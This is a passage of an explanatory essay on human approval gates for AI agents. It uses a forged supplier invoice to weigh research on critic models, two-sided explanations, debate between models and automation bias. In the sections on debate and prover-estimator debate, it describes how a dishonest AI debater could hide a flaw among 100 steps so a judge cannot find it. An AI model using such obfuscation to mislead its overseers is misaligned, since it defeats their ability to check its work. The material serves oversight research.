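Knowing where a premise came from doesn't show that it is true. The software used by Jain and colleagues guaranteed that each quotation appeared on the web page, but they warned participants on screen that the evidence "might still be untrustworthy, insufficient, or irrelevant".

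Suppose the fraudster has broken into the supplier's real mailbox. The email comes from the correct address, its headers are valid, and a label naming the supplier's accounts department as the source is accurate. The passage matches the premise and the timestamp is recent. All five displays could work correctly and the company would still lose £180,000. An honest clerk who mistypes a digit would cause a similar problem.

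Agreement between sources can be misleading too. If an assistant copied the new account number from the email into the supplier's file yesterday, the finance manager might see that the two match and count them as two pieces of evidence when they are one. Origin tracking can show that the number in the file came from the email.

To find out whether the premise is true, she still needs to check it independently by calling the supplier on the number in the original contract, or on one recorded in the file before the email arrived. She should ask which account the supplier uses without reading out the new account number, since a busy clerk might just agree with her.

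Bayes' rule shows why the choice of number matters. If the person who answers confirms the new account, then

odds of forgery after the call = odds before × P(confirms | forged) ÷ P(confirms | genuine)

Suppose, as before, that one in 50 such emails is a forgery, that the call exposes four in five forgeries, and that the supplier fails to confirm a genuine change 2% of the time. The fraction is 0.20 ÷ 0.98, and the chance of forgery falls from 2% to about 0.4%, which reduces the expected loss on this payment from £3,600 to about £750. If she instead calls the number in the email, the fraudster will confirm the account every time. The fraction becomes 1 ÷ 0.98, and the chance of forgery stays at about 2%, even though she feels more confident.

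None of these experiments tested call-backs, so the four-in-five figure is an assumption. The nearest real case is the student who confirmed his doubts about a malicious code change by running the code himself. A call to the supplier can verify the bank account, but not whether the supplier delivered everything it charged for. Warehouse staff can check that by counting the goods, and the budget holder can say whether she signed the order.

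## Giving the reviewer the case against the proposal

The finance manager will call the supplier only if she has doubts about the account. The agent's rationale is unlikely to raise any, since it explains why the company should pay. She can look for objections herself, or a language model can write them for her in one of four forms.

| Form | How to produce it | What she might read about the payment |
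|---|---|---|
| Two-sided explanation | Ask one model for reasons the proposal might be right and reasons it might be wrong | The goods arrived and the invoice matches, but the new account rests on a single email |
| Adversarial summary | Ask a model for the strongest short case against the proposal, and print it beside the rationale | Nobody has confirmed with the supplier that this account is its own |
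| Critic model | Train or prompt a model to list faults, each tied to a line of the proposal | Premise 8: the agent did not verify who sent the email |
| Debate | Have two models argue for opposite decisions and answer each other over several rounds | One model argues for paying, the other for refusing |

In all four, the model has instructions to object, so it will object to sound proposals as well as faulty ones. The objections help the reviewer tell the two apart only if they are more convincing when the proposal is faulty. Otherwise they make her stricter with both, or she learns to skip them.

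### Reasons for and against

Palod and colleagues tested two-sided explanations on maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow the subject but probably couldn't solve the problems. Each judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong.

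The study had five conditions, with 25 people in each. One group saw only the answer. A second also saw the reasoning trace, which is the long working the model generates before it answers, and a third saw the answer with a summary of that trace. The other two groups read an explanation written afterwards by a different model. One group's explanation was one-sided, arguing that the answer was right. The other's was two-sided, with up to 250 words for the answer and up to 250 against. The last column shows the d′ values implied by the acceptance rates.

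| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that only the two-sided explanation improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The full trace had a slightly higher d′ than the two-sided explanation and the same overall accuracy, 60.4%. With either the two-sided explanation or the summary of the trace, people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than with no explanation, though the paper describes this pattern as unique to the two-sided explanation.

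The experiment is also too small to rank the conditions. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, and the gap between the two-sided explanation and no explanation is about seven judgements. If every judgement were independent, each d′ would have a margin of error of about ±0.36. The true margin is probably wider, because each person made eight judgements.

The two-sided explanation's one advantage in the table is that people accepted wrong answers least often with it. They accepted 57.3% of all answers, the same share as with no explanation, compared with 64.5% for the trace and 66.0% for the one-sided explanation. If a bad approval does far more harm than a needless refusal, the two-sided explanation is the better choice at the same d′. A manager might get a similar result by showing reviewers the trace and telling them to be stricter.

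A case against a right answer can also mislead. In one published example, the answer was correct, so the model listed mistakes someone might have made, such as getting a sign wrong in an integral. A reader who could follow the integral would see that the answer didn't contain that mistake, but another reader might see a reason for doubt. Among people who said they already knew the answer, 61.5% of judgements were right with the two-sided explanation and 80.0% with no explanation. Very few judgements fall into those groups, so the difference may be due to chance.

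*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) found no drop in acceptance of wrong suggestions when an explanation compared the AI's choice with an alternative. The paper suggests this was because the alternative was even worse whenever the AI was wrong, so people sensibly picked the better of two bad options. A gate avoids this problem because the alternative to approving a payment is holding it, which is right whenever the AI's account is false.

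### A short case against

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) comes closest to testing an adversarial summary. Participants answered quiz questions, or diagnosed patients if they were doctors, then saw an AI's recommendation and could change their answers. After each problem, they rated their trust in the AI out of 10. GPT-4o wrote one or two mild reasons why each recommendation might be wrong, in the style of "bronchitis is the likely diagnosis, but it is possible that...".

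The study measured how often people switched to a wrong recommendation after first disagreeing with it. When the interface showed the counterargument only when a person's last trust rating was above 8, these switches fell by 10% to 23% in those high-trust moments. This happened with doctors and with both versions of the quiz.

The benefit was smaller when the counterargument appeared every time. In the quiz with an overconfident AI, people with high trust who always saw a counterargument did worse than those who never saw one. The researchers suspect that people read counterarguments less closely when they always appear. The groups had only 20 or 30 people each, but the explanation is plausible, and it fits the approval fatigue in Claude Code.

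This is a problem for a company that wants to print a summary of "reasons not to pay" beside every invoice. Most gates don't measure the reviewer's trust, but the company could show the summary only for large payments, or when a decisive premise came from outside. It could also require the summary to give details that would apply to very few emails, such as "The supplier has used the same account for nine years, and this change arrived two days before the due date." The reviewer will soon stop reading a warning like "The email may be forged," which applies to every email.

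### Critics that list faults

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a language model to criticise summaries of stories and articles by imitating thousands of criticisms written by people. They then asked paid reviewers to find faults in summaries, either unaided or while shown eight of the model's criticisms. Some of the summaries were deliberately misleading, and their writers had recorded the flaw they planted.

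Reviewers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the criticisms and 27% without. The writers of the misleading summaries also judged whether each fault that reviewers reported was valid. The valid share barely changed, at 71% with the criticisms and 73% without. But reviewers reported more faults when they had the criticisms, so the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. That increase may be acceptable, since reviewers also caught 18 more planted flaws in every 100.

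Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a critic called CriticGPT at OpenAI. The training worked roughly like this:

1. Contractors took code written by ChatGPT, inserted subtle bugs and described each one.
2. The model wrote several critiques of the altered code.
3. The contractors ranked the critiques, knowing where the bug was.
4. The researchers used those rankings to train the critic by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

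Knowing where the bug was made the contractors less likely to prefer a critique that only sounded right.

CriticGPT caught substantially more inserted bugs than contractors paid to review code, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each example. It also invented bugs and raised trivial points far more often than they did. A person working with the critic invented fewer bugs than the critic alone and caught about as many real ones. People in these teams often deleted the critic's comments but less often added their own, so they may well miss the same faults the critic misses.

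McAleese and colleagues found that a longer list of alleged faults is more likely to include the real one, but also more likely to include false ones. Their search method has a setting for the length of the list, but they did not know which setting was best. For a gate, the best length depends on how long the finance manager takes to dismiss a false fault, and on whether she is still reading carefully when she reaches the real one.

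They also ran the critic on answers that a first contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic flagged a problem and a person reviewed the answer again with its critique, the person found a serious problem 24% of the time. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, the figure was 6%. The comparison overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, and some reviewers may have believed a mistaken critique.

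AI critics have since improved a great deal, but they still report false faults alongside real ones. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists rated reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. One AI reviewer spotted a physiologically impossible heart rate, caused by numbers printed in the wrong order. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), which summarises the research, reports that GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of correct, important and well-supported criticism, against 48.2% for the top-rated human review. But its individual criticisms were correct less often than the human reviewers'.

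The same summary describes two less encouraging tests. Son and colleagues (2025) tested models that are now old on 83 published papers containing 91 errors that the papers' authors had confirmed. No model found more than 21.1% of the errors, and at most 6.1% of the faults any model reported were confirmed errors. A reader would have to check about 16 reported faults to find one confirmed error, though some of the other 15 may also have been real.

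Dycke and Gurevych (2026) made 391 edits to accepted papers that broke the link between a finding and its evidence, and 540 harmless edits for comparison. The AI reviewers' scores, tone and choice of topics did not differ significantly between the two sets of edits. This is worrying for approval gates, because a critic is supposed to notice when the evidence no longer supports a proposal.

Critics sometimes report faults that don't exist because they haven't seen the evidence. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026) gave AI reviewers the text of papers without the figures, and some of them still made confident, detailed criticisms of the figures. This was rare, but such a criticism looks just like one from a reviewer who has seen the figure. A critic that had never opened the delivery note could report that the signature was missing.

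Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review*, argue that missed faults and unsupported allegations need opposite corrections, so a designer should measure them separately. Their system tests each criticism against specific evidence, searches separately for faults the review missed, and can defer when it can't settle a point. A critic at a gate could do the same, and print beside each alleged fault the line of the delivery note it relied on.

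### Debates between two models

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two models defend opposite answers, and a person who can't work out the answer alone judges between them. The method rests on the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. A finance manager who sees only the agent's rationale is in much the same position as a judge with one adviser.

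Two early papers by Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had discouraging results. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, people saw one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer to a question about a long text they had not read in full. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* added a round of counterarguments. In both, people did about as well without any arguments as with them.

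*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used longer debates about stories that the debaters could quote from but the judge could not read. Some debaters were people and others were language models. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o argue about COVID-19 claims before 68 judges, half of whom were sceptical of mainstream views on the disease. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known technologies, and its experiments involved 507 people in total.

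| Subject and debaters | Judges right, one-sided adviser | Judges right, debate |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, human debaters | 74% | 84% |
| Stories, AI debaters | 80% | 78% |
| COVID-19 claims, GPT-4o | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| Little-known technologies, Claude Opus 4.5 | 48.8% | 57.6% |

Debate led by about 10 points in three of the four rows. In the fourth, the AI debaters of 2023 quoted less than half as much of the story as people did, and the AI advisers were poor at arguing for wrong answers. That weakness made the advisers less dangerous, but better models don't have it. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that judges became less accurate as a single adviser became more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters became more persuasive.

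The last row is weaker evidence than it looks. Judges in the debate group started at 41.3%, below what guessing would give, and those with an adviser started at 51.3%. The percentages imply groups of about 92 and 80 people, so the nine-point gap between their final scores could easily be due to chance. But the rise within the debate group was statistically significant.

#### What the average hides

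A gate designer needs more than the 10-point gain in accuracy to work out how many more faults the reviewer would catch. Rahman and colleagues make this possible by reporting separate results for right and wrong advisers. Judges ended up rejecting a wrong adviser's position 37% of the time. About half of the judges who started with the right answer gave it up when a wrong adviser disagreed.

Each debate has one right side and one wrong side. If the judges were equally accurate whichever side was right, they rejected a wrong position 70% of the time and a right one 30% of the time.

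| | Wrong position rejected | Right position rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided adviser | 37% | 16% | 0.7 |
| Debate | 70% | 30% | 1.1 |

Debate nearly doubled both the catch rate and the false alarm rate. The higher d′ shows that the judges became better at telling right from wrong, not just stricter. But if only 10 proposals in every 1,000 are faulty, debate would catch about three more of them and cause about 137 more needless refusals, or roughly 42 for each extra fault caught. At £50 per needless refusal, each extra catch would cost about £2,100, which is worth paying to stop a £180,000 fraud but not when the proposals are a stream of small refunds.

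Debate's advantage over a single adviser was larger for judges with mainstream views about COVID-19 (15.2 points) than for sceptics (4.7 points, not statistically significant).

#### Style and speaking order

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether presentation could sway the judge. They generated 68 debates about detective stories, in which one model accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, they rewrote one side's speeches to be longer, use more jargon, repeat an early point or include a logical fallacy, without changing the underlying evidence.

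The 369 judges shifted towards the side whose speech was rewritten by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. The researchers kept only rewrites that swayed at least one AI judge, so an ordinary long-winded speech might have less effect. Speaking order mattered more, as judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

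Of the judges who explained their decision, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. They may have been better at the task to begin with. Still, it makes sense for a reviewer to ask which facts each side relies on before considering how well it argues.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) goes further by having the models work together, instead of competing, to reduce their disagreement to a few simple points that the judge can verify. For the payment, the two models might agree on seven premises and report that the decision depends on whether the supplier sent the email. The finance manager would then only have to answer that question, not judge competing arguments.

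### A flaw hidden among many steps

Some arguments have a flaw that even an expert opponent can't locate. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Barnes reported it in 2020, after it arose in debates between people.

Suppose a dishonest debater breaks a false claim into 100 steps, one of which is wrong. Each step looks about 99% likely to be true. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false, but can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere. A judge who checks five steps at random has a 5% chance of finding the mistake. A dishonest debater could also make the same complaint about a sound argument with 100 steps, and the judge would have no good way to tell the flawed argument from the sound one.

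Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different kind of debate, which puts the burden on the side making the argument:

1. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks one probability and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The two repeat the process on that claim, until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge.

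If the prover can't point to a bad estimate, the estimator wins. In the example, the estimator can give each of the 100 steps a 99% probability of being right. If the steps are independent, the whole argument has only a 37% chance of being right (0.99^100). The dishonest prover can't point to a bad estimate, because it doesn't know where the flaw is either.

However, the estimator can also defeat some sound arguments. A sound argument that needs all 100 steps to be almost certain fails if each estimate is slightly low. The method therefore rejects even a true claim unless the prover can find a "stable" argument for it, one whose conclusion holds when the probabilities change slightly. A programmer could provide one by running many overlapping tests, so that no single test has to be conclusive.

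Under these conditions, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win with a true claim. They also prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using a similar amount of computing power. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem caused by how an earlier version defined stability. The result is about training AI models, so it doesn't predict how well a finance manager would do.

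It does suggest a sensible rule for gates. If a proposal has so many steps that neither the reviewer nor the critic can say which one might be wrong, the agent should have to supply a shorter argument or stronger evidence, because failing to find a mistake is a poor reason to approve it. The finance manager does not have this problem, since the invoice proposal has only eight premises. She can see which premise to doubt, but she can't tell from the email whether it is true.

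### When the critic reads the same email

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate debate with two models arguing about a change to some software. One claims that the code works and cites the manual for a library it uses. The other replies that the live system runs a different version of that library. The debate is useful because a person can settle it by looking up the version, without relying on either model or understanding the rest of the code.

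If instead the only record of the version is a falsified file, and both models and the judge rely on it, the models will agree about the version and the judge will have nothing to settle. Similarly, if someone had altered the stories before Michael and colleagues ran their debates, both sides would have quoted the altered text.

The same thing happens with the invoice. If the critic gets only the folder that the agent read, its critique (c) adds no evidence about whether the email is forged (s) to what the folder (x) already contains:

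P(s | x, c) = P(s | x)

The same limit applied to the agent's rationale, and neither using a more capable critic nor adding more critics removes it. Ten critics that approve the same email provide only one piece of evidence, as does a debate between two models that have both read it.

A critic with the same folder can still catch the agent's misreadings and inventions, and warn that the change of account looks suspicious. But if one in 50 emails announcing such a change is a forgery, and the finance manager refuses every payment that draws this warning, she will reject 49 genuine changes for each forgery she stops. The warning is much more useful if it prompts her to ring the supplier.

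Now suppose a critic can sometimes consult evidence that the fraudster did not write, and that it exposes 60% of corrupted premises when it can. If half the cases offer only the shared record, then

catch rate = 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 0% = 30%

The zero includes only faults that the critic exposes, because a nervous reviewer might still refuse some of the other forgeries. The company can improve the 30% by buying a better critic or giving the critic access to more sources.

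| Critic | Cases with separate evidence | Catch rate | Expected loss per forged £180,000 invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposes 60% | Half | 30% | £126,000 |
| Exposes 90% | Half | 45% | £99,000 |
| Exposes 60% | All | 60% | £72,000 |
| Exposes 90% | All | 90% | £18,000 |

Even a perfect critic would catch only half the forgeries if it had separate evidence in half the cases. In this example, the company gains more from giving the critic access to separate evidence in more cases than from improving the critic.

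A critic needs its own access to sources, including at least one that the author of the doubtful premise could not have changed. To catch the forgery, the critic needs something beyond the agent's notes and the original email, such as the original contract, the supplier's file as it stood before the email arrived, or the bank's record of the name on the new account.

The experiments support this rule indirectly. Summarizing earlier research, Carro and colleagues report that debate beat a single adviser when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Without that advantage, debate did not consistently beat judges who answered alone. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that, with human advisers, many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured relevant evidence, which an opponent with the same text can point out. McAleese and colleagues observe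 that models correct their own work more reliably when they get extra information at that stage. In all these cases, though, the hidden text or extra information was genuine.

Each objection should also state what the critic looked up and what it found, such as "The contract lists a different bank account, and the file has no record of a change before Tuesday." "The sender may not be genuine" is only a suspicion, which the critic could raise about any email. If the critic had no separate source, it should say so and give the finance manager the supplier's phone number from the contract and the question to ask.

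## Ordering and pacing the review to reduce deference to the AI

The finance manager may decide not to call the supplier even if she has the phone number and the right question to ask. The agent has recommended paying, its proposals have been right for weeks, and eleven more are waiting. Her company can try to make her less deferential by changing what she sees first, how many cases she gets in one sitting and how much work it takes to refuse one.

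### Why people go along with a machine

Part of automation bias is anchoring, in which the first answer a person sees pulls their own answer towards it. Mitchell and colleagues note that people agree with an AI system more often if they see its decision before forming their own. Experience offers little protection. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but they anchored on the prices as heavily as students did. The students admitted this, while the agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the property, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement.

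Automated cues also make people less likely to look for other information or think hard about what they have, according to Skitka and colleagues, quoted in *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine. In the payment case, searching less is probably a bigger problem than anchoring, because the finance manager needs evidence from outside the email to discover the fraud.

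Trust may also build over a run of correct answers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram had a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

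| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. But all 27 radiologists saw the ten correct suggestions first, so we can't tell from the experiment how much those contributed to the errors. Anchoring alone might have produced similar error rates.

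*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the accuracy of an AI's first answers affects how people judge later ones. The researchers showed 2,784 online workers ten tables from companies' emissions reports. Each table came with a figure supposedly extracted by an AI but actually chosen by the researchers, and the workers judged whether it was correct. The first three figures were all right for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half. This made no meaningful difference to how people judged the next seven, four of which were wrong.

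Three cases may be too few to build or destroy trust, so the result may not apply to someone who has seen 300 good proposals. Still, it casts doubt on whether a few obvious AI mistakes at the start of a session would keep reviewers alert. The programmers who had just seen a visible failure also seemed to lose their caution quickly.

The participants' general attitudes mattered more than their first impressions. About 1,200 of them had answered a survey on AI and automation a week earlier, and the sceptics among them caught more errors than the enthusiasts. The sceptics also rejected more correct figures, but they were more accurate overall. Attitudes can't be randomly assigned, so this doesn't show that teaching reviewers to be sceptical would have the same effect.

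### How far people follow an AI's lead

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual references. One group received recommendations with no errors. For the other group, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six.

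| Average over all six patients | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

The averages understate the effect of the flawed advice, because both groups had good advice for the other three cases. If the groups did equally well on those three, the doctors given flawed advice chose the right diagnosis only about 62% of the time when the advice was wrong. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted the AI, so the effect on those who read the bad advice may have been larger. The age of the model, ChatGPT-4o, hardly matters because the researchers wrote the errors.

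The trial does not show that the doctors would have done better with no AI, because the comparison group had correct advice. That advice presumably helped, which may explain some of the gap between the groups. The trial also had no untrained group, so the training might have reduced the damage without preventing it.

Reviewers may intervene least where the AI is most wrong, which is where they would be most useful. In a 2021 experiment described in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*, Sele and Chugunova asked 292 students at ETH, a technical university in Zurich, to predict other people's maths test results from short personal profiles. The students could get an estimate from a statistical model or from other people, and some could adjust it. They adjusted estimates with large errors less often than estimates with small ones, and by smaller amounts. Overall, their adjustments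 made the estimates less accurate.

Sele and Chugunova relate their findings to automation bias, since the students were less willing to adjust the model's estimates than nearly identical ones from people. But the students neglected large errors from both sources, probably because they saw only the same sort of profile that the estimates were based on. If a profile suggests a strong student but that student did badly, the model's estimate will be far too high, and a person reading the same profile has no reason to correct it. The finance manager is in the same position with the forged email.

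#### Experts who did not mention the agent

Every estimate in the maths experiment had a right answer. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment for Anthropic on decisions that don't have one. The researchers asked 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, to analyse data with Claude Code and then advise a fictional farming cooperative whether to expand or end an advisory programme.

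Each analysis involved four decisions, and each decision had two defensible options. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) gives the example of whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent. A coin flip set which option the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it. The specialists did not know about the coin flip.

Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, some of them nearly word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

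Both options were reasonable, so this result doesn't measure how often specialists miss errors. A specialist with no strong preference loses little by taking the agent's suggestion, and working with the agent seems to have had large benefits. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article, adds that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The late registration is unlikely to explain an effect as large as 86% against 50%.

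The agent's influence on the final advice is less certain. Its preference on that last question shifted the recommendations by 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). But in an exploratory analysis, the agent's randomly assigned preferences predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The small choices along the way seem to have determined much of the outcome. A reviewer at a gate sees only the end result, and may approve it without realising that the agent made any choices to reach it.

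### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

If reviewers defer to the AI because they see its answer first, the obvious remedy is to make them give their own answer before they see it. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept a machine's answer.

In an early study, *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs in which people decided before seeing the AI's answer, had to wait for it or had to ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the answer and an explanation immediately, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

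Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, expected a similar benefit but did not find one. They had 48 doctors and final-year medical students classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI system whose stated accuracy was 96%. The researchers set the advice to be right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half of the participants saw the advice before each recording. The other half classified the recording first, then saw the advice and could change their answer.

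Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, participants who saw the advice first scored 65%, and those who made their own judgment before seeing it scored 52%. All the advice in that block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so these scores are also the rates at which participants rejected wrong advice.

The trial is decent evidence against a large benefit from judging first, at least for this task, but it does not prove that judging first is harmful. The pattern over the four blocks differed between the groups (p = 0.037), but with 24 people in each group, the 12.5-point gap in the last block has a margin of error of about 14 points. The true effect of judging first in that block could plausibly range from a loss of 27 points to a gain of two.

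The group that judged first gave its initial answers before seeing any advice, and the accuracy of those answers stayed roughly level across all four blocks. The participants could therefore still tell a normal heart from an abnormal one, but they gave up correct answers after seeing wrong advice. Their confidence in their first answers also fell from block to block, although their accuracy didn't. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the system. Only six of the 48 reported afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and 18 did so when asked directly about changes.

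An AI is rarely wrong ten times in a row. The last block also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, which was meant as an extra warning but may simply have confused people. Still, the specialists in Anthropic's study behaved in much the same way. Those who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent argued for the other option than when it agreed with them.

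Judging first can also make reviewers defer too little, by committing them to a bad first impression. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* notes that doctors frequently dismiss correct AI suggestions in favour of their own initial view. In the first block of the heart trial, participants would have scored 90% by accepting everything the AI suggested, about nine points more than they actually scored.

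In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) had 400 people answer each question themselves before seeing a language model's advice, then tested three ways of discouraging them from relying on it too much. The measures reduced overreliance but generally failed to make people better at choosing when to rely on the advice.

#### A first judgement from the same email

A more basic difficulty is that a reviewer who judges first, free of the agent's influence, can still take a corrupted premise from the same source the agent used. Suppose the finance manager opens the folder before seeing the agent's proposal, reads the fraudster's email, and writes down the new account as the one she would pay. When the agent proposes the same account, she feels that two independent judgements agree, though both came from the email. She may now be less inclined to call.

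A better first question is one she has to answer from a different source. She could write down the account number from the original contract before she sees the email or the proposal. That number would differ from the one in the proposal, and she would have to explain why. This independent check is limited, since a genuine change of account would produce the same mismatch, but it gives her a definite reason to ring the supplier.

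It also suggests a better use for a first judgement than in the heart trial, where participants who disagreed with the AI could only replay the same recording. At a gate, a disagreement could instead trigger a check of the disputed fact, and the reviewer could keep her first answer until the result came in. No experiment described here tested this.

### The effort of saying no

Beck and colleagues also varied how much work it took to reject a figure. Some participants only had to mark it as incorrect, while others also had to type in the correct value. Those who had to type rejected fewer figures overall, so they let more wrong ones through but also rejected fewer correct ones.

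Overall accuracy was slightly higher with the typing, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared in a fuller statistical model. The extra work therefore made people more reluctant to reject a figure without making them noticeably better or worse at judging one. That may suit a task where both mistakes cost about the same, but at a gate where a bad approval costs £180,000 and a needless refusal costs £50, it makes the more expensive mistake more likely.

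Many approval gates make it harder to refuse than to approve. Approving takes one click, while refusing means filling in a form with a reason and perhaps talking to whoever wanted the payment made. If the form also requires the correct account number, the finance manager can't refuse on suspicion alone, because she doesn't know the number until she has called. She should be able to hold a payment with one click and the words "not yet confirmed".

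A company could go further and require the extra work for approval. By the same logic, reviewers would approve fewer proposals, catching more faults but also raising more false alarms. Beck and colleagues did not test this. They found that a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no meaningful effect, though the bonus was only 75 pence.

The kind of error made a much bigger difference than the typing or the bonus. Participants caught 82% of figures with mistyped digits, about 77% of those copied from the wrong year or category, and only 31% of those with errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. 79% of participants also rejected one correct figure that only someone with specialist knowledge could recognise as correct, and changing the form can't make up for knowledge a reviewer lacks.

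### Choices for an approval gate

None of these experiments involved a payment gate, and most of the choices a designer has to make have only indirect support.

| Choice | Standing | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Show the sources before the recommendation | Some evidence | Quotations without a verdict helped people in one experiment by Jain and colleagues, but not after more practice |
| Ask for the reviewer's own decision first | Mixed evidence | Less overreliance in 2021, no benefit in the heart trial |
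| Make refusing as easy as approving | Good evidence that effort matters | Beck and colleagues found fewer catches, and fewer false alarms, when rejecting took more work |
| Ask for a fact from an independent source first | Only plausible | No direct test |
| Check the facts when the reviewer and the AI disagree | Only plausible | No direct test |
| Require a written reason for risky approvals | Only plausible | Explanations in Anthropic's study often repeated the agent's |
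| Limit the cases in one sitting | Plausible, with indirect evidence | Catch rates fell during Claude Code sessions, but nobody assigned session length at random |

#### What to show first

For the invoice, the screen could first show the proposed action, then the account number from the contract, then the sentence from the email. The agent's rationale for paying would stay hidden until the finance manager had chosen which two facts to check. This takes longer, so it makes more sense for a payment to a changed account than for a routine one.

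The screen should probably not show the agent's advertised accuracy. A figure such as 96% is an average over earlier cases, and the reviewer can learn almost nothing from it about whether this email is genuine. In the heart trial, the advertised accuracy may have helped persuade people that they were the ones making mistakes.

#### How many cases in a sitting

The research does not establish how many reviews a person can do before tiring. Claude Code's testers blocked fewer dangerous commands late in a session, but in the heart trial, the accuracy of unassisted answers held steady over 40 recordings, with an optional break after 20. Fatigue probably depends on the task. Judging 40 recordings may be less tiring than clicking through 40 harmless prompts, because each recording requires a careful judgement.

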